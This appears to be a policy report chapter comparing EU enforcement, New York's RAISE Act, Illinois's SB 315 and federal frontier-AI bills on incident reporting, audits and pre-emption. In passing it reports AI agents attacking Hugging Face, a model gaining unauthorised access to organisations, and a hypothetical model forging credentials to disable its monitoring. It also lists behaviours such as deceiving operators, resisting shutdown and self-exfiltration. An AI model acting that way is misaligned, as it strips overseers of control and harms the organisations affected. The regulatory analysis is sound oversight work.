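The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests that day, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). The questions covered safety and copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

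The Commission's language became sharper after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*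 (2026).

Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act's text supports both views. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the research models it was training. But Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and the Code's signatories accept that they should manage risk both before and after release.

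The Commission may be able to avoid the question for now. Both companies sell other models in Europe, so it can ask how they secure and test those, and the answers may also reveal much about their research practices.

By early December 2026, published accounts of the AI Office's work included no fines, restrictions or recalls. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers European enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The requests show that the Commission is willing to question American companies, but they do not yet disprove Leicht's point, because asking for documents is politically far easier than fining or restricting those companies.

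### Disputes over cost and secrecy

Kaplan had a point that the Code goes beyond the Act. Article 55 does not mention the Code's commitments to treat cybersecurity breaches as incidents, report every six months or give outside researchers free access after release. But a company that thinks these commitments go too far can decline to sign the Code and meet the Act's duties in another way, as Meta chose to do.

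The costs are easiest to justify for the largest developers, which spend far more on building a model than on documenting it. The Code lets smaller companies file less detailed Model Reports. According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and provide the full European paperwork only in Europe. Safeguards built into the model are harder to limit to one market.

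Uncertainty about who the rules will cover is a more serious problem. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or create a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption. A year later, the threshold in the amended Act was unchanged. A mid-sized company whose model is well behind the frontier could fairly complain that it may have to follow a process designed for OpenAI and Google or persuade the Commission that it is an exception.

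Other critics want more public scrutiny. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If even legislators learn about incidents from companies' announcements, confidential reports will do little to inform the public. The Code has no equivalent of California's anonymised annual report on incidents.

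The case for confidentiality is that companies can tell a regulator things they could not safely publish. A full account of how a model helped with a weapon, or how its safeguards failed, could help future attackers. The AI Office can also compare reports from competing companies and order changes, which the public cannot do.

That defence depends on the Office having enough skilled staff to read what it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 in the AI safety unit, with higher pay and faster hiring to compete with AI companies for talent.

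The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public and for companies that build on other companies' models, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what developers send it. Under the Code, signatories must also offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories are exempt from this duty for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

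## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

The EU's AI Office can order a company to withdraw an unsafe model from the European market. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have let a court block the release of an unsafe model, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite, based on California's SB 53, that removed this power. Illinois's SB 315 also copied most of SB 53, in 2026, but added the annual independent audit that California had dropped.

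### The bill that New York's legislature passed

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the compute cost more than $5 million. A company became a "large developer" once it had spent over $100 million training such models. Because the test was spending rather than revenue, the bill would have covered the well-funded start-ups that SB 53 excuses from having a plan.

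Before deploying a model, a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and let state officials see a nearly unredacted copy on request. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have deployed a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

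The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban under strict liability, which means that people can break a rule without being careless. This classification is partly right because the ban had no exception for a developer that honestly misjudged its model. But a court would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and the developer's precautions would probably have affected that decision.

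The bill also had a much wider definition of a reportable event than SB 53. A "safety incident" included any known case of critical harm. It also included any of the following, if the event provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm:

- a model acting by itself in a way that no user had requested;
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
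- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

If thieves had copied the weights of a leading model, its developer would probably have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, even if nobody had been hurt.

### The governor's rewrite

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her opening proposal was almost a copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025), and legislators won only a few changes to strengthen it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with a version that takes effect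 on 1 January 2027.

| Subject | Bill passed in 2025 | Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who must write a plan | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Unreasonably risky models | Ban on deployment | No ban |
| State access to the unredacted plan | On request | No automatic right |
| Records of tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No requirement |
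| Reportable events | The wider list above | Same definition as SB 53 |
| Public report with each model | No requirement | Required |
| Risk from internal use | No separate report | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Available | Not mentioned |

Hochul had a point about specificity, because developers would not have known what "unreasonable risk" meant until a court ruled. But her version has no standard at all for how safe a model must be. The legislature could have kept the ban and told the courts what to consider, as SB 1047 did.

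The rewrite also made some useful additions to the 2025 bill: a public report with each model, regular summaries of internal risk, and a channel for the public to report incidents.

Comparisons of California's and New York's laws sometimes confuse the 2025 RAISE bill with the amended act. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists court orders among the amended act's remedies and gives "demonstrable evidence" as its test for incidents. Both come from the 2025 bill and are not in the amended text.

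### The 72-hour report and the new office

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A large frontier developer must publish a framework on the same ten subjects as under California's SB 53, but it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. Gluck suggests the change of verb may make no practical difference, which seems right. The words "in detail" matter more because they should make it easier to challenge the thin frameworks that SB 53 probably allows.

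New York requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose engineers discover on a Monday that a model has forged credentials to switch off its monitoring, and the company's lawyers take another eleven days to decide that this qualifies. On the natural reading, the report was due three days after the engineers' discovery, but the company might argue that the "or" allows it to count from the lawyers' decision. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, which avoids this problem. Neither state specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, so the reporting period might not start until a manager hears about an engineer's discovery.

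The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must pay DIGIT's running costs for this work, which should make it easier to hire specialists. The office is starting small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September 2026.

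Large developers must also register with the office, name their main owners and contacts, and renew the registration every two years. A company may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration, and the fine for doing so is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James, who alone can sue for the larger penalties, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

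DIGIT's power to make rules may be New York's most important addition. The office can write regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring developers to report what happened after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office. DIGIT could therefore require developers to explain an incident's causes, which the initial "short and plain statement" need not do.

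It is less clear whether the office could require reports of events that injure nobody. The office cannot rewrite the act's definition of a critical safety incident, but it could try to use its separate power over reporting to demand information about serious control failures. A developer would probably argue that the legislature deliberately left those events out.

A rule about how companies build their models would probably fall outside this power and need a new law, because the act's examples of further requirements all concern information. Hochul, however, said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reports.

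New York's incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, as California's are. But DIGIT may pass the reports and the summaries of internal risk to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share the reports between states, which would help states with little expertise. But New York's exemption does not bind other states, so DIGIT would have to check that the recipient's law kept the reports confidential.

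### Illinois's version

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill is now Public Act 104-0538. Under the official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection start in 2027.

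| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Cal OES | DIGIT | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Power to write rules | No general power | Yes | No general power |
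| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | New protection for safety staff | No provision | New protection for safety staff, and for any employee who discloses a violation |

All three states use the same thresholds for compute, revenue and catastrophic risk, and the same definition of a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois too, then, a loss of control or theft of weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Pritzker signed the Illinois act five days before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, so both states adopted the definition before that incident tested it.

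Illinois improved on California's whistleblower protections by amending its general Whistleblower Act to cover employees who in good faith disclose "any violation" of the new law. The amendment does not limit who may receive the information, so on its face it could protect an engineer who went to a journalist. But it covers only violations, so an ordinary employee who found a danger that broke no rule would have to rely on the state's older protections.

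Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Similar bills are pending in other states, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks. A company can satisfy most of the three laws' requirements with one framework and one set of model reports. Only Illinois also requires an audit, and the published findings will be available to everyone.

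### How the audit works

A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. Section 10 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor must check whether the company did what it promised there.

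If a framework promised that outside testers would attack a model's safeguards before release, an auditor could ask for the testers' contract, access records and findings, and compare their dates with the date of the release decision. If the company had approved the release before the testing finished, the auditor would have to decide whether this deviation was "material", a word the act does not define.

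Incident reporting falls outside the audit because it is in section 15. An auditor could check whether the company followed the incident-handling procedures that its framework must describe. But the Illinois General Assembly did not ask auditors to determine whether the company reported every incident it was required to report to the state.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking.

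The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- an assessment of the company's internal controls;
- the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they had;
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. They may ask for access to the report, but the company can still remove trade secrets and other sensitive material. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who routinely sees the full evidence. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first findings may not appear until late 2028 or later.

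A bad report would give the Attorney General a detailed account of how the company broke its framework, whereas the Midas Project had to build its case against OpenAI from public documents. Breaking the framework is separately punishable, but a bad report does not stop a company from releasing a model or automatically lead to a fine.

Illinois protects the auditor's independence by banning the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can switch the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to call a deviation immaterial. The act does not define "financial interest". If the term means only ownership, a firm could audit a developer while selling it consulting or safety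 testing.

The state does not license auditors either. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with a federal draft that would license and oversee them.

### Vague promises and scarce auditors

Like SB 53's penalties, an audit that checks a company against its own promises is hardest on companies that make precise promises. Suppose one developer commits to 20 days of outside testing before each release and another commits to "appropriate" outside testing. Both then allow only three days. The auditor should report a deviation by the first company but may well find that the second complied.

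An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill, printed by the State Senate, contained a partial solution. It required an annual audit, and Illinois's audit clause repeats much of its wording. It also required a developer's protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it, so the auditor could have reported the word "appropriate" as a failure in itself. New York dropped both the audit and the specificity rule before passing the bill, and Illinois adopted only the audit. Illinois also has no equivalent of the clause in California's July 2025 draft that required auditors to identify passages too unclear to assess.

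The Illinois wording is less strict in other ways. The earlier New York version required reporting of "any identified instances of noncompliance", while Illinois requires reporting of material deviations. The New York version would also have let officials read the audit report with only the redactions that federal law required.

Supporters of audits can reply that an auditor has plenty of facts to check even when a framework is vague. It can find out whether an assessment took place and whether senior staff saw it before a release. It can also compare the published summary of test results with the results themselves, since a misleading summary would break section 10 however loosely the company had written its framework. This last check is probably the strongest argument for the Illinois law, because outsiders who can read and criticise a vague framework still cannot see whether a reassuring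 summary left out the worst results.

Audits may also push developers to make their frameworks more specific. Auditors have to explain their methods and recommend ways to improve compliance, so an honest auditor could publicly state that a promise was too vague to test. But the Illinois act doesn't require auditors to say so, and a company that pays for the audit may prefer an auditor who won't. Illinois could fix most of this problem by adding the specificity rule from the earlier version of New York's act.

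The shortage of qualified auditors worried people in Illinois as well as California. Legislators amended SB 315 to clarify auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets. The changes followed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state emergency agency and the Secure AI Project, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, which gave firms almost 18 months after the signing to prepare.

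That may be enough time, because few auditors will be needed. SB 53 first covered five companies, and even twice that number would need only ten audits a year. An accounting firm can also qualify by contracting with safety specialists instead of employing its own. However, the specialists who know these models best may already work for the developers as paid testers. The act's rule on financial interests applies to the auditing firm, but for individuals on the audit, the act requires only that the report disclose their conflicts.

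The Future of Privacy Forum describes independent verification as a middle ground between companies assessing themselves and governments reviewing them directly. Unlike the company, an auditor isn't selling the model, and the state doesn't need to hire a full team of AI scientists. But the auditing standards that Illinois refers to come largely from finance. They cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how to judge a test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen. Until specialists agree on standards for such tests, auditors will be better able to confirm that a company ran a test than to judge whether it was good enough.

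## The federal bills of 2026

Two members of Congress had already proposed a stricter version of Illinois's annual audit requirement when the state's governor signed it into law in July 2026. Under their proposal, the federal government would license the auditors. In exchange, federal law would override, or pre-empt, much of the Illinois act and its counterparts in California and New York. A much shorter bill would require only incident reports and leave the state laws in place. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

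### The Great American AI Act

In early June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Much of it dealt with schools, jobs, cybersecurity and research. The part on frontier models closely followed the state laws, including California's 15-day deadline for incident reports.

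The draft defined those incidents more broadly than the states do. Any loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights would have counted, whether or not it hurt anyone. Any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" would also have counted. Read literally, that phrase could include every time a user talked a chatbot into answering a question it should have refused, so a popular service might have had to file thousands of reports a day.

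Large developers would also have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and every six months after that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The organization would have checked whether the company had complied with the law, as an Illinois auditor must, and whether its safeguards were adequate, which Illinois does not require. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models for companies that volunteer them, would have run the system. The draft authorised $100 million a year for the center for three years. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the draft gave no agency a veto over a model's release.

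The draft set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and counted each day of a continuing violation separately. Zweifel-Keegan considers this a vast increase on the state penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests it might be less strict, because New York and Illinois allow $3 million for a repeat violation and set no clear daily cap. Zweifel-Keegan's view is more convincing for continuing violations. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could face a $30 million penalty under the draft, while a California court would probably count one violation and impose at most $1 million.

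The clause would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people used one. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that development and use can be separated this way, since a law about chatbots might require a company to change how it trains the model. The clause also covered much more than catastrophic-risk laws. Trahan's office said it would displace a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

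The Washington Examiner reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but expected opposition from both parties. The sponsors then spent seven weeks reworking the parts on frontier models into a separate bill.

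### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier has all the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
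| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Framework, annual audit, registration and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

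The bill's spending test covers some well-funded start-ups that SB 53 leaves out. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would need a framework under the bill but not under California's law. If it had earned nothing, it would not need one under the bill either, because a large developer must meet both the spending test and the earnings test.

The bill would let the Commerce Department raise these thresholds but not lower them. When setting them, officials would have to consider improvements in training efficiency, even though such improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

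### Minimum requirements, registration and redactions

The FRONTIER Act would address the main criticism of California's SB 53, which is that it sets no minimum standard for frameworks. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements and would then review them every year. The rules could, for instance, make every developer state a measurable threshold for help with biological weapons and the safeguard it would apply once a model crossed that threshold.

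The drafting needs work, however. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that frameworks must meet the minimum requirements, but the section that requires a framework, and carries the penalties, does not mention those requirements. That section's list of subjects also omits two that California includes: how a developer applies safeguards after finding a dangerous ability, and how it manages risk from internal use. The first omission looks like a slip, since another item on the list mentions "such mitigation". The second is harder to explain, because the June draft covered that subject. The Under Secretary could probably restore both by regulation.

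The office may also be short of staff. The bill authorises no money for it, apart from fees to cover the cost of registration.

Large developers would have to register every year, identify their main owners and contacts, and pay the fee. The fine for developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies.

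Companies could redact their published documents on much the same grounds as in California, but they would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so an official could compare the two versions without first suspecting a breach. The bill also lets a company delay publishing a transparency report when it releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary receives the report by then.

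### The annual audit and the licensed verifiers

The annual audit requirement comes almost word for word from Illinois. A large developer would hire its first auditor within a year of enactment and publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report. It would also send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who had opted in.

The federal audit covers only compliance with the company's framework, while Illinois also asks auditors to check the transparency reports and compliance with the ban on false statements. A federal auditor might therefore not have to compare a reassuring public summary with the test results behind it.

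For the very largest developers, the licensed verification organisation would partly make up for this. It would have access to unredacted records and to staff, and would report to the Under Secretary and the company simultaneously at least every six months. Its task would be to judge whether the company's safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The simplest reading is a comparison of expected values:

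anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe

Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in expected benefits but had a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model would pass, even though many people would refuse that risk. The formula also requires a probability that nobody can yet estimate well. Still, it gives the verifier a standard that the company did not write, which an Illinois auditor does not have.

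A verifier would have some reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

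After each assessment, the company would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was enough. The bill does not expressly require the company to carry out the recommendations. The duty to hire a verifier would start one year after the first one is licensed, but the bill sets no date for that licensing, so the assessments would never begin if no organisation qualified.

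### Incidents without injuries

The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a model's use of deception against its developer, on the same conditions as in SB 53;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

Only the last category requires harm, whereas the state laws also require death or injury for the first two. The bill also drops the June draft's category of failed safeguards, which would have produced the most trivial reports.

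The bill does not define "loss of control". A broad reading would cover any agent that left its test environment, even briefly, while a narrow reading might cover only a model that its developer could not stop. The Under Secretary would have no general power to decide which reading applies. A developer facing daily fines would be wise to report under the broad reading, but a developer that wanted to avoid attention could defend the narrow one.

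A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The initial report could be as brief as one to Cal OES, although the Under Secretary could require more by regulation.

The Under Secretary would review every report from a developer and send Congress and the President anonymised totals each year from 2028. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the individual reports. The Under Secretary could not subpoena a company whose report had too little detail, but could order a new assessment of a very large developer after an incident. Incident reports might not stay secret, because the bill exempts verifiers' assessments from federal freedom-of-information requests but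 not incident reports. Officials would have to rely on existing exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

### Penalties and emergency orders

The bill keeps the draft's penalty of $1 million per violation per day. Unlike SB 53's penalty, it applies to every frontier developer, including small ones. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could also ask a court to order compliance. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, a court could therefore order the company to publish an assessment the law required, whereas under SB 53 it can only impose a fine.

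The federal bill is weaker in other respects. It bans false statements only if a developer makes them knowingly and in a transparency report. California's ban also covers interviews, blog posts and testimony. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act does not. An employee could send the Under Secretary a report as a member of the public, but would have to rely on other laws for protection against being fired.

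The biggest addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Companies could ask for a quick hearing and challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

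It is unclear when the Secretary could use that power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of disaster. A model that could help people make a biological weapon might present such a risk every day, even if nobody was about to use it that way. A Secretary could use that reading to act early, or to threaten a company the administration disliked. The bill relies partly on the courts to limit abuse. It also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on this ground.

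A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only companies in the top tier would have to use a verifier. Incident reports from smaller companies would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on to the Secretary.

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. This preemption is narrower than the June draft's. A state could still require summaries of training data under a law unrelated to catastrophic risk. States could also keep general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchases. The California Attorney General's nuisance and unfair-competition suit against OpenAI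 relies on general laws, so its main claims should survive.

Whistleblower protections probably would too, because the three areas concern what developers disclose and who checks them, not how they treat employees. But if an Illinois employee were protected only for reporting violations of the state's AI act, that protection would cover less, because fewer of the act's duties would be enforceable.

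The draft's pre-emption would have ended after three years, but the bill's has no end date and would begin as soon as the bill became law, before most of the federal duties. If that happened on 1 March 2027, the states could no longer enforce their reporting rules from that day. The Under Secretary would have until late August to open the federal reporting channel, and developers until March 2028 to publish frameworks. A single sentence in the bill would be enough to let state laws stand until their federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a research group that otherwise praised the bill, wants this change, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

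The clause bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. "New" could be read to exempt duties that a state imposed before Congress acted, including those in SB 53. The sponsors clearly intended the clause to cover SB 53, since the summary from Trahan's office lists it as a target, along with the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court would have to decide between the two readings. The bill also does not make pre-emption depend on the federal duties remaining in force, so if a court struck down the disclosure rules as compelled speech, states might still be unable to enforce their own.

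Trahan's office collected praise for the bill from across the field, including from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". He also thought passing it would be a "heavy lift". Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In late August the sponsors were still pushing for the House to consider the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

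The bill, H.R. 9925, has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action as of September. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it under new committee leaders, because Democrats will control both chambers (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

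### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill that covers only incident reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would not require a framework, transparency report or audit, and it has no clause overriding state safety laws. The version on Moran's website, dated 23 June, leaves the bill number and the committee blank.

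The bill also has no compute threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, giving particular weight to what a model can do. A small, specialised model could therefore be covered. That would meet Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but developers would not know whether the law covered them until the Secretary had written the rules.

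A developer would have seven days to report any of the following:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to escape oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights;
- an ability to give serious help with cyberattacks on important systems;
- an ability to give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
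- an unprompted ability to speed up AI research considerably, if this could have serious implications for security or public safety;
- a near miss, in which only luck or some other factor outside the developer's safeguards prevented serious danger.

The Secretary could add to the list. Most of the items on it are warning signs, and some are model abilities rather than events. If a company's tests showed that its unreleased model could help a novice make a pathogen, the company would have to tell the government within a week. Under the state laws, it could wait until the model's release to publish a summary of the result.

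The first category is so broad that companies could have to report a very large number of events. If a company ran ten million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 involved an attempt to get around a safeguard, it would have 100 events to report daily. The bill excludes some behaviour that appears only in tests designed to provoke it, but it has no rule for grouping similar events. The Secretary would have to write one, and the bill's instruction to minimise "undue reporting burden" would support doing so.

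A company would have to describe known causes and failed safeguards in its reports, and update them as it learned more. The Secretary could share the reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The Secretary would also have to inform congressional leaders and committee heads, and do so within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or continuing. The Secretary could subpoena records and fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the reporting rules.

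Nobody could use a report in a civil or criminal case against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information in it to regulate that developer. Exceptions would apply for enforcing the reporting duty itself and for preventing a risk to security or the public. Prosecutors could still bring a case with evidence they found independently.

These limits give companies a reason to be candid, but they could make it harder for officials to act on what they learn. If a series of reports showed Commerce that one company's test environments kept failing, it could respond to the danger, but the company could challenge any lasting rule as an unlawful use of its reports. The exception for preventing risks would probably cover an urgent measure, but a court would have to decide how much further it extended.

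### One national rule or several

In announcing the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argued for a uniform standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". OpenAI made a related proposal in June, which it called "reverse federalism". Under the proposal, Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

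The patchwork of state laws is not yet much of a burden for frontier developers. One framework satisfies most requirements in California, New York and Illinois, and the differences in deadlines, recipients and audits cost little for a company with $500 million in revenue. The patchwork argument becomes stronger if more states act and their definitions diverge. A company cannot sensibly train a different model for each state, so the strictest state could end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislature. The federal government also has expertise in weapons and intelligence that a state emergency office lacks.

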